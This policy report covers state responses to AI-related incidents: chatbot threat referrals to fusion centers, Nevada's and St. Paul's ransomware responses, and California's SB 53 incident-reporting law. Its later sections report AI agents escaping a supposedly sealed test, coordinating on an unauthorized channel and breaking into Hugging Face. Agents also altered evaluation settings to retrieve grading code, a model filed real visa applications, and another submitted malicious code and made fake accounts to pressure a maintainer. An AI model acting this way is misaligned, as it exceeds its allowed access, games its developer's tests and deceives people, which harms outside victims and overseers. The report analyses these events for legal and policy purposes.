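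Police can also go to the company first, though this helps only if they already suspect somebody. OpenAI (2026) accepts emergency requests from governments under the same standard of death or serious injury. According to its report for the second half of 2025, it received 10 requests in that period and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

### Proposals to require a warning

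No state appears to have enacted a law that requires an AI company to tell police about a dangerous user. California's Adam's Law comes closest, but it covers children who threaten to harm themselves and gives companies a choice between notifying a parent and connecting the child to a crisis line. Reports under California's AI incident reporting law go to Cal-CSIC, the state's cybersecurity center, but that law covers model failures, not threats by users.

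Pressure for more is growing, though the most visible state proposals take another route. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies on December 3 to expand safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence. Neither proposal would itself require a company to alert the authorities, although the threat of a large fine might encourage it to.

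Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, favors a duty to report. He told OPB that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Banking shows how such a duty can go wrong. Banks face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions and very little risk for reporting innocent ones. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023, and investigators never look closely at most of them.

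### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The following example illustrates this with assumed round numbers.

Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot in a given month, and 100 of them reveal in their chats that they are planning an attack. Suppose also that the company's software flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be excellent performance on such a vague task. It would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people.

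Human reviewers then read every flagged case. If they dismiss 99% of the innocent users and keep 90% of the planners, the company refers 89 planners and 1,000 innocent people to the 80 fusion centers, where an analyst needs eight hours to check each person.

| | Planners | Innocent users | Chance that a case is real | Cases per center per month | Analysts needed per center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
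| Software alone | 99 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | 63 |
| After human review | 89 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |

A center with about 16 analysts would be overwhelmed if companies forwarded everything their software flagged. It could handle 14 reviewed cases a month, about one of which would involve a real planner. The quality of the companies' reviewers therefore matters far more to a center than the accuracy of the software. A law that scared companies into skipping the review would badly hurt centers.

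The share of referrals that are real depends on how rare real plots are. If there were 10 planners instead of 100, the centers would get 9 real cases and the same 1,000 false ones, so about one referral in 110 would be real. Either way, police would look into a thousand innocent people each month, and would visit some of them at home because they had been writing a crime novel.

OpenAI's actual figures are much smaller than these. Even if all of its roughly 200 referrals in three months had gone to American fusion centers, each center would have averaged fewer than one a month. Staffing can't explain why there were so few. The company may have found few dangerous users, or it may still set a high threshold for referrals. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how many cases the reviewers declined to refer.

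### Objections to involving fusion centers

The centers have a poor record with intelligence. In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, after a two-year bipartisan inquiry, judged the reports that DHS officers sent from the centers "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely". It examined 610 draft reports from 13 months in 2009 and 2010 and found that DHS had cancelled 188 of them. The subcommittee could not find one that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. DHS could not give an exact figure for its spending on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

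DHS called the findings out of date and inaccurate, and they are now much older. The subcommittee was also judging reports about terrorism written for the federal government. Checking a named person against local police files is a narrower task, which a center is better placed to do than an AI company. But the Brennan Center has more recently faulted DHS for failing to ensure that centers use federal money and staff properly, so oversight is probably still weak.

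Surveillance of lawful speech is a more serious worry. In 2009 Missouri's fusion center circulated a report on the militia movement that treated support for third-party candidates and for Ron Paul, a Republican congressman, as possible warning signs. The state withdrew it after protests. Chat logs reveal far more about people than public signs of political support, such as bumper stickers, and centers have not always kept their files safe. In 2020 hackers stole a huge collection of police documents, many of them from fusion centers, and activists published it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, also objects that centers share data with federal immigration agents even in states whose laws restrict such cooperation. A user reported for an angry message could face consequences unrelated to violence.

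The privacy rule in Part 23 offers some protection, but only once information enters a database it covers. States could go further by requiring centers to delete a chatbot referral within weeks if police find no danger, and by forbidding its use for anything except preventing violence. Federal officers inside the center might still see the tip before it was deleted.

The last objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police are listening, and some of them will then get no help. Therapy provides some evidence for this. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared American states before and after they adopted rules on when therapists must warn of a patient's threats, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided the most dangerous patients. A chatbot can't avoid anyone, and it is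 less clear that it helps violent people, so the finding applies only partly to chatbots. It still suggests that a broad duty to report could lead to more deaths. A narrow threshold of the kind OpenAI now describes should deter fewer people, provided that users know what it is.

### What fusion centers have done so far

There is no public record of a fusion center detecting or containing an AI-caused incident. The Las Vegas police run the region's center, the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center, but the findings they announced about ChatGPT came from the investigation after the explosion. Tumbler Ridge is in Canada, outside the American network. Centers rarely publish what they do with individual tips, so one of OpenAI's 200 referrals may well have passed through a center without the public knowing.

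OpenAI promised Canada's ministers a direct point of contact for their police, but it has announced no such arrangement with American fusion centers. A state could ask for one before it has a case of its own, and settle who answers at night, what the company will send, and which police force to contact when the company knows only a user's email address and city.

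## Nevada's 2025 ransomware attack and how states coordinate cyber incidents

On August 24, 2025, a criminal used ransomware to lock the servers behind much of Nevada's state government. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The attack was not caused by AI, but it is the best-documented recent test of the arrangements a state would use if an AI system broke into its networks, because the response would begin the same way.

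### Nevada, May to September 2025

The Governor's Technology Office, which runs the state's networks, published an after-action report that November. The attacker had been inside the networks for more than three months.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days from the encryption |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | A state employee looking for a system administration tool downloaded a fake copy, which installed a hidden way in | 102 before |
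| June 26 | Antivirus software quarantined the fake tool, but the hidden way in kept working | 59 before |
| August 5 | The attacker installed software that recorded screens and keystrokes | 19 before |
| August 14–16 | The attacker moved between servers, reached the state's password vault and took the credentials of 26 accounts | 10 to 8 before |
| August 24 | The attacker deleted the backups and encrypted the servers around 1:30 a.m.; staff noticed the outage about 20 minutes later | 0 |
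| September 20 | The state finished its main recovery effort | 27 after |

The attack disrupted more than 60 state agencies. State offices paused in-person services the next day, though 911 call-taking continued, according to the Nevada Governor's Office's *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025). The Department of Motor Vehicles closed its counters, and gun dealers could not get background checks. Decisions on food stamp eligibility also stopped, and The Nevada Independent listed restoring them among the priorities from the after-action report. The state still paid its employees on time.

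Tim Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, ran the technical response, and the Office of Emergency Management hosted a web page with updates for residents. The FBI opened a criminal investigation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps others defend their networks, sent specialists to search for further intrusions. Most of the outside labor came from companies. Mandiant investigated, Microsoft helped rebuild the systems, Dell worked on recovering data, and the law firm BakerHostetler advised on privacy.

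Nevada refused to pay a ransom and recovered about 90% of the affected data. The state did not need the rest to restore essential services. Contractors cost about $1.3 million, which the state's cyber insurance covered. Fifty employees also worked about 4,200 hours of overtime in four weeks, or roughly 84 hours each, which brought the total cost to about $1.5 million.

The total is low for an attack on a whole state government. Cameron Call, technology chief of a Las Vegas security company, told Newsday that he thought Nevada "got lucky" and doubted that the figure covered the economic cost of the shutdown. It probably did not, since the after-action report includes the state's spending but not what residents lost while waiting for a license or a benefit decision.

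It is also unclear what data the attacker took, if any. Mandiant found that the attacker opened more than 26,000 files and packed some of them into an archive, but found no evidence that the archive left the network. The attacker also erased logs, so evidence of a transfer may have been lost.

Nevada recovered well from the attack but detected it late. Staff received a warning on June 26 but did not trace it to the attacker's backdoor, and they learned of the intrusion only when machines stopped working. The after-action report recommends a central security operations center, where analysts would watch all the state's networks, and a single system for monitoring every computer.

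### St. Paul, July 2025

St. Paul, Minnesota, noticed its attacker much sooner. The city says its monitoring software picked up suspicious activity on Friday, July 25. Staff later shut down many of the city's systems to isolate the attack. Mayor Melvin Carter declared a local emergency the following Tuesday and asked the state for help.

*Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (Walz, 2025) noted that the city was already working with the state's technology agency and an outside security company. The attack had exceeded what both the city and its contractors could handle, so Governor Walz activated the National Guard the same day. The Guard's eight-year-old cyber unit had never before deployed to an attack on Minnesota computer systems, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025).

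Thirteen Guard specialists helped restore the city's systems and determine what data the attack had affected. Minnesota had not called in the Guard for a cyberattack before, but Louisiana had sent Guard specialists in 2019 to school systems hit by ransomware. One expert told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that he had never heard of the practice.

St. Paul also refused to pay, and a gang called Interlock published some of the city's files. The city had about 3,500 employees reset their passwords in person over three days so that stolen ones would be useless.

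Minnesota used the Guard again after ransomware struck Winona County on April 7, 2026. Walz authorized the help the next day, according to MPR News' *Walz authorizes National Guard to help Winona County respond to cyberattack* (2026). The county took its systems offline but kept its emergency services running. A governor can evidently deliver Guard specialists within a day or so of a request, which is quick for a government, but some attackers need only a few hours.

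### What a state can send

A state security chief has authority mostly over state agencies. In Florida, that means 35 agencies with about 202,000 devices. Florida's nearly 500 counties and municipalities can ask the state for help but do not have to.

Many local governments need help from their state. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee on May 21 that many local governments in her state have no dedicated IT staff. Some joined the state's security program without software to monitor their computers or a formal plan for an attack. Tennessee law does not require the state to help them, but the state does so because an intruder in one county's network can reach others.

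State cyber centers, such as the Ohio Cyber Integration Center, are meant to connect these networks. Since September 2025, an Ohio law has required local governments to report an attack to the state within seven days and forbidden them to pay a ransom unless their council or board votes to approve it. New York requires local governments to report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, and had received 202 reports under this rule by May 8, 2026.

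New York runs more of its local governments' cyber defenses than most states do. Its Joint Security Operations Center had 65 analysts in 2025, and Guard members now work there full-time on state duty. The state also supplies counties and cities with software that watches each computer for suspicious behavior and can respond automatically. By May 2026, it covered about 103,000 local computers.

At the same House hearing, Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, gave evidence that the software works. Local governments and agencies reported 14 ransomware incidents to the state in 2023, when the program began, and none in the first four months of 2026. At the 2023 rate, the state would have received four or five reports in those four months. A new law should have increased the number of reports, so better reporting can't explain the drop. But gangs may have moved to easier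 targets elsewhere, and Ahern was asking Congress to fund programs like this one.

Some states also keep a reserve of volunteers. Michigan started the first in 2013. Ohio's Cyber Reserve, created in 2019 under the state's military department, trains and vets civilians who work in computer security. The governor can call them up to help a town or school district, and the state pays them while they serve. A reserve costs little to maintain and gives counties help from people they could not afford to hire. In a widespread attack, though, the volunteers' regular employers may need them at the same time.

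Guard members face the same conflict, since many have civilian technology jobs, and states can't quickly train more of them. The Minnesota National Guard (2026) told legislators that specialized cyber training takes seven months to two years. Its teams bring their own laptops, forensic software and cellular internet, so they can work in a city whose network is down.

### Federal help, and how much of it is left

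Congress passed a law at the start of 2021 requiring CISA to appoint one of its own employees as cybersecurity state coordinator for each state. The coordinator advises on risk, helps with exercises, shares threat information and is the main federal contact for a state or county preparing for or responding to an attack. Coordinators answer to CISA's director, and governors can't give them orders.

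The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is older and is run by a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security. Members get help with incidents and access to a round-the-clock operations center, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. If a county in Oregon reports an attacker's internet address, members in Georgia can block it the same day. MS-ISAC provided free services to about 18,000 organizations, including schools, public hospitals and utilities.

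DHS ended its funding agreement with the nonprofit on September 30, 2025. CISA (2025) described this as the agreement's planned end and a move to a new model, in which CISA supports states with grants, free tools and expertise. The nonprofit needed more than $1 million a month to keep the services going, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*, and it began charging membership fees. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology testified in May 2026 that the MS-ISAC and its sister organization for election offices would probably lose about two-thirds of their government members. Those that leave will mostly be small and poor jurisdictions. The members that stay are also worse off, since they no longer hear about attacks on those that left.

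CISA has had trouble filling the gap because it lost about a third of its workforce in a year. Ahern said New York now gets less of the agency's time, and that the threat intelligence the state receives from CISA and DHS's intelligence office has declined in quantity and quality. But CISA's specialists reached Nevada within days, even after many of the cuts.

The cybersecurity grant program that Congress set up in 2021 has also lapsed. It required states to direct 80% of their share to local needs. Tennessee used about $21 million to protect nearly 90,000 local computers and train more than 21,000 local employees. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that the program's original run ended in September 2025 and that a House-backed bill to extend it to 2033 has not moved in the Senate. In November, officials from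 Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the program, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

States are still spending money from earlier awards, under rules that have changed twice. In August 2025 DHS barred them from spending it on the MS-ISAC. North Dakota's security chief told StateScoop that he had hoped to buy a membership for the whole state. In June 2026 FEMA, which manages the grants, allowed recipients to buy MS-ISAC services individually but not as a bundled membership, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. By October the Center for Internet Security was announcing, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants could pay for membership too. The rules are now close to what they were before August 2025, but there are no new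 grants, so the money will run out.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with one another and with governments, may end even sooner. A stopgap keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the law lapses, a company's lawyers may want to review a warning before the company sends it to a state.

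Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked DHS for a plan in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026) and covered by CyberScoop, he asked how the department would help states and localities assess their systems, learn of newly found flaws, get fixes to the right operators and install them quickly, test their defenses, and find skilled staff. He requested answers by July 1.

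DHS does not appear to have published such a plan by early December. The June change to the grant rules partly addressed one of Schumer's complaints. Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to give the MS-ISAC $50 million a year, saw it as a response to his own pressure. The change does not specify whom a county should call when an AI model finds a vulnerability in its water system's software.

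### What AI hacking changes for small governments

Ahern testified that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack had fallen from weeks to hours. Many governments install security updates once a month, so a flaw could be open to attack for most of the month. Darby warned that intruders can move from one system to another within minutes or seconds, and that vendors may have no fix ready when an attack starts.

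An AI agent might do in an afternoon the work that took Nevada's attacker 102 days. Jain cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks that would take human operators days. The institute found it especially capable against small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and many counties have systems like that. An attack that fast would not leave anyone two months to follow up on a warning, a chance that Nevada missed in June.

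A comparison from New York suggests that software can respond quickly enough. In 2024 an intruder got into a county computer after someone filled in a fraudulent government form. The state's monitoring service found and removed the intruder in 37 minutes. A similar intrusion at a county without the service took about two days to clear. These are only two cases, and the state picked them. But the service handled 1,178 incidents across New York governments in one 30-day period in 2025, and only 40 needed a person to step in.

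Attackers can also reach many more victims with AI agents. A human gang has to choose where to spend its time, which gives small towns some protection. If an AI agent does the work, attacking a small town takes almost no effort. New York alone has more than 20,000 local bodies eligible for federal cyber grants. A security executive told Axios for *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* that at some of the smallest organizations, the person in charge of computers might be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson.

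States built their reserves of skilled responders to handle a few victims at a time. Minnesota sent 13 Guard specialists to St. Paul. A standard Army cyber protection team has 39 members, so a full team could handle three attacks of that size at once. Texas mounted a larger response in August 2019, when ransomware hit 23 of its local governments on the same morning through a company that managed their computers. The state got teams to all of them within about a week. If an AI agent attacked 200 towns, a governor would have to decide which ones to help first.

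Defenders could use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do, but states have had trouble getting access to the models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, mostly large technology companies. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted defenders, including those in state and local government. On May 4, 2026, officials from 14 states, led by New York, wrote to the leading AI companies asking to join such programs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since briefed state officials, and Anthropic made a separate security product available to all its customers.

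Axios found that some governments were in no hurry to get access to the AI models, because they could not fix the flaws a model would find. Chris Grove, a strategist at a security company, said that adding AI to poor security would produce "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve". He is right about towns with no technical staff, but access is more useful to a state operations center, which could scan hundreds of local networks and fix the worst flaws itself. Ahern wants Congress to give the models to state operations centers and fusion centers as soon as federal agencies get them.

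States don't have long to settle this. Schumer's letter cited an estimate that models like Mythos would be widely available in six to twelve months, a period that began in November 2026. In a survey released in April, 47% of state security chiefs said they lacked confidence in their ability to fend off AI-enabled attacks.

### An attacker with a developer and no criminal

If an AI agent broke into Nevada's network during a company's test, with no person directing it, each part of the incident response system would still have a role.

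| Part of the system | What it could still do | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| State security chief | Disconnect machines, cancel stolen passwords, call in contractors | Usually has no emergency contact at AI companies and cannot order them to stop an agent |
| State cyber center | Spot the same behavior on several networks and isolate computers automatically | Sees only the networks that share their data with it |
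| Volunteer reserve | Rebuild computers in small towns | Too few people for many victims at once |
| National Guard | Restore systems for a city that has run out of staff | Arrives after a request and an order, probably a day or more into the attack |
| CISA's state coordinator | Connect the state with federal experts and with victims elsewhere | Works for a smaller agency and has no power over the developer |
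| MS-ISAC | Warn its members about the flaw the agent used | Lists of known malicious files and addresses help less if the agent writes new code for each victim |

An AI-caused incident may leave no criminal to arrest, but the FBI seldom arrests ransomware gangs in time to help their victims anyway. Two years after the 2019 attack in Texas, the Justice Department charged a Russian man and seized $6.1 million, but did not have him in custody. An AI developer is easier to reach because it has an office, lawyers and money. If an AI system had caused Nevada's incident, the state could have tried to recover its $1.5 million from the developer in court.

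The developer's record of the agent's commands could also replace much of the work that Nevada paid Mandiant about $250,000 to do, and it would show whether an archive of files had left the network.

All of this depends on knowing that an AI agent was involved and whose it was. A ransomware gang announces itself because it wants to be paid, but an agent that was copying files or looking for passwords would have no reason to. Nevada did not notice its human intruder until the servers failed. A state might well hear of an agent's break-in first from the developer, if the developer noticed it and knew whom to call. Otherwise, investigators would have little to start from except the address of a rented server.

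Even a willing developer would need the victim's help. A company running thousands of agents needs the times and addresses from the state's logs to work out which agent is responsible. States could prepare by sending copies of their logs to a separate system, where an intruder on the main network can't erase them. New York's operations center already collects data from many systems. Keeping separate copies of logs would also help against human attackers.

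After switching off the agent, the state would still have to change every stolen password, as St. Paul did, and rebuild whatever the agent had damaged. The attacker's access could also remain open if the agent had created accounts or left programs running. This happened in Nevada on June 26, when antivirus software removed the fake tool but did not close the attacker's way in. Nevada's recovery took four weeks, and nearly all of that work began after the attacker had finished.

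Depending on the same company for defense is also risky. If the developer could stop the agent only by taking the whole model offline, any state center using that model to find intruders would lose it during the attack.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to run an agent on rented servers, where the model's developer can't stop it. The state would again have to look for the person running the agent, and only the company renting out the servers could shut it down quickly. Ahern asked Congress to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and act on reports of abuse, both of which are largely voluntary for now.

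## California's AI incident reporting law and the Hugging Face break-in

Since January 1, 2026, California has required some AI developers to report their worst incidents to the state under Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, the first state law of its kind, in September 2025. About six months after it took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

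### Who must report, and what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand of the best AI chips of 2023 would need almost four months at full speed to do this, so few companies qualify. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large" frontier developers and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. A California State Assembly committee analysis points out that the law sets no standards for these documents. The company only has to explain whether and how it assesses and reduces the risk.

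California's *SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists some exclusions, such as information available elsewhere in much the same form.

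All frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents". The term covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

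Except in cases of deception, a developer has nothing to report until someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a leading model, perhaps the worst security failure an AI company could suffer, the company would not have to report it to California unless someone was injured as a result.

### Deadlines, the portal and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A company that discovered one on July 20 would have until August 4. By comparison, New York gives its towns three days to report a cyberattack.

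If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting section of the statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, gives police and public safety agencies as examples, so the report might go to a sheriff and never reach Cal OES. The deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If an agent is loose in a hospital's network but has not yet harmed a patient, the 24-hour rule does not apply unless the agent has also deceived its developer, even though a warning would help most at that point.

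Reports go through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's defense against cyberattacks. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also invites the public to use the portal, so the victim of a break-in or a worried researcher could file a report. The agency must review developers' reports but can ignore the public's. Cal-CSIC also pays for California's public bodies to join the MS-ISAC, a threat-sharing network that now charges its members. It could use the network to warn counties about an agent if it learns of one.

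A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to name the victims or hand over the agent's logs, and the statute gives Cal OES no power to demand them. To learn more, the state would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or the attorney general's power to investigate.

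Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They could help with an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a company's own testing. But a company could summarize a risk assessment accurately without describing a particular incident.

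A large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must also report, but the penalty does not apply to them. The attorney general might still be able to sue them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

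Local governments have a small part in this system. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the list does not include counties, cities or school districts. SB 53 also bars them from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform.

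METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's agreement. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how OpenAI was scoring the test, and less by stealing the answers.

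OpenAI has described a related episode on July 19, in which it says five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this account in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

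Anthropic soon disclosed four break-ins by its own models during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026), and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department site (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

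The public learned of these events from the companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, takes this as evidence of gaps in the reporting laws. It notes that OpenAI formally notified authorities in the European Union. California, OpenAI's home state, said the company had no duty to report the same event.

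### The break-in under the four definitions

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The table shows how each definition applies to what OpenAI and METR have made public.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | The agents entered the systems of a company that stores many models' weights | Death or bodily injury, and any public sign that the agents took or changed a frontier model's weights |
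| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack by AI models without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | The agents acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI did not stop them in time | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents got around OpenAI's isolation through a channel it had not authorized | Possibly deception, and possibly proof of a material increase in catastrophic risk |

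The officials are clearly right about every definition that depends on harm. Nobody was hurt, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. A California Legislature analysis of the bill also supports a narrow reading, since it describes the reporting system as one for incidents "that have materialized".

The deception question is harder because that definition does not require harm. It depends on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", whether the test was designed to elicit the behavior, and whether the event showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

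The state's best argument is that the agents' conduct was "deceptive." Their channel worked only because OpenAI believed they were isolated, and if some of them knew this and kept quiet to preserve the channel, a court could reasonably call that deceptive. But an agent that gets past a barrier has not necessarily misled anyone, and posting on an unauthorized message board is closer to breaking a rule than to lying. METR also found that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring, which does not suggest a plan to hide from OpenAI. The main evidence would be the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds.

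The testing exception seems less helpful to OpenAI. SB 53 excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. OpenAI could reply that it had told the agents to break through defenses, but it had told them to attack practice targets. The exception makes the most sense for tests that tempt a model to deceive its developer so that researchers can observe it. If it covered everything that went wrong during any security test, it would cover most of the incidents disclosed in 2026.

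It is arguable whether the break-in showed an increased risk. The agents had a trivial goal, a test score, which is far from a billion dollars in damage. However, the definition depends on what the event shows about danger, and a joint attack by 700 agents on an outside company would reasonably make a larger attack seem more likely than before. SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase, but the company's own published risk assessment would be a sensible one. If a developer had told the public that its agents could not leave the test environment, an event that proved otherwise would show more risk than the company had described.

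The July 19 episode is a stronger candidate than the break-in. OpenAI uses evaluation results to judge how capable and how safe its models are, and agents that change the settings can make those results false. That looks much more like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring than an attack on Hugging Face does. Whether it qualifies would still depend on what the five agents changed and why.

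So the state's reading is defensible, but the text does not require it, and no court has ruled on it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports, but that case rests on older laws. A cautious company would have filed a report anyway, since SB 53 does not prevent developers from reporting events that may not qualify, and a mistaken report would do the company almost no harm. But after the state's announcement, a company's lawyers can cite the Hugging Face break-in as an official example of an event the company need not report.

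A model can also deceive somebody else without triggering the law, because SB 53's definition covers only deception aimed at the developer. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), but the deception was aimed at the maintainer rather than at Anthropic.

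### Wiener and Newsom

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and its tougher predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after an unusual intervention by eight members of Congress from California. Pho reports that after the break-in, Wiener said the veto had been a mistake.

He has a good case on this point. SB 1047 would have required companies to report, within 72 hours, an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its list of such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not raise the risk of a critical harm, but the state would not have needed to find deception or an injury. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down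 completely.

In 2024, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed and which has the same limit. He got a narrower bill partly because companies wanted one. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

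The governor has not defended the definition since the break-in. He has said that new incidents call for stronger laws, and he has revived parts of the bill he vetoed, including the shutdown requirement that politicians and journalists call a kill switch.

### From OpenAI's request to the governor's order

In August, before Newsom asked for a stronger law, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its change of position may well be sincere, since the break-in embarrassed it badly. But an amendment would also bind its competitors and draw attention away from the harder question of what OpenAI itself should have done in July, when it could have sent Cal OES a report without any change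 to the law.

On September 18 Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In its preamble he cited agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security measures and hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, until November 16 to recommend changes to the law after consulting Cal OES and national experts. He wanted advice on four:

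| Change to study | How it would differ from SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Put state-approved verification organizations inside large developers' labs to audit and test models | SB 53 requires companies only to describe the part that outsiders played in their risk assessments |
| Have outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments | Companies write and publish these themselves |
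| Require a working kill switch, with regular outside checks | SB 53 has no shutdown requirement |
| Widen "critical safety incident" to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |

The last item suggests that Newsom accepts his officials' reading, since there would be little reason to rewrite the definition to cover the recent incidents if it already covered them.

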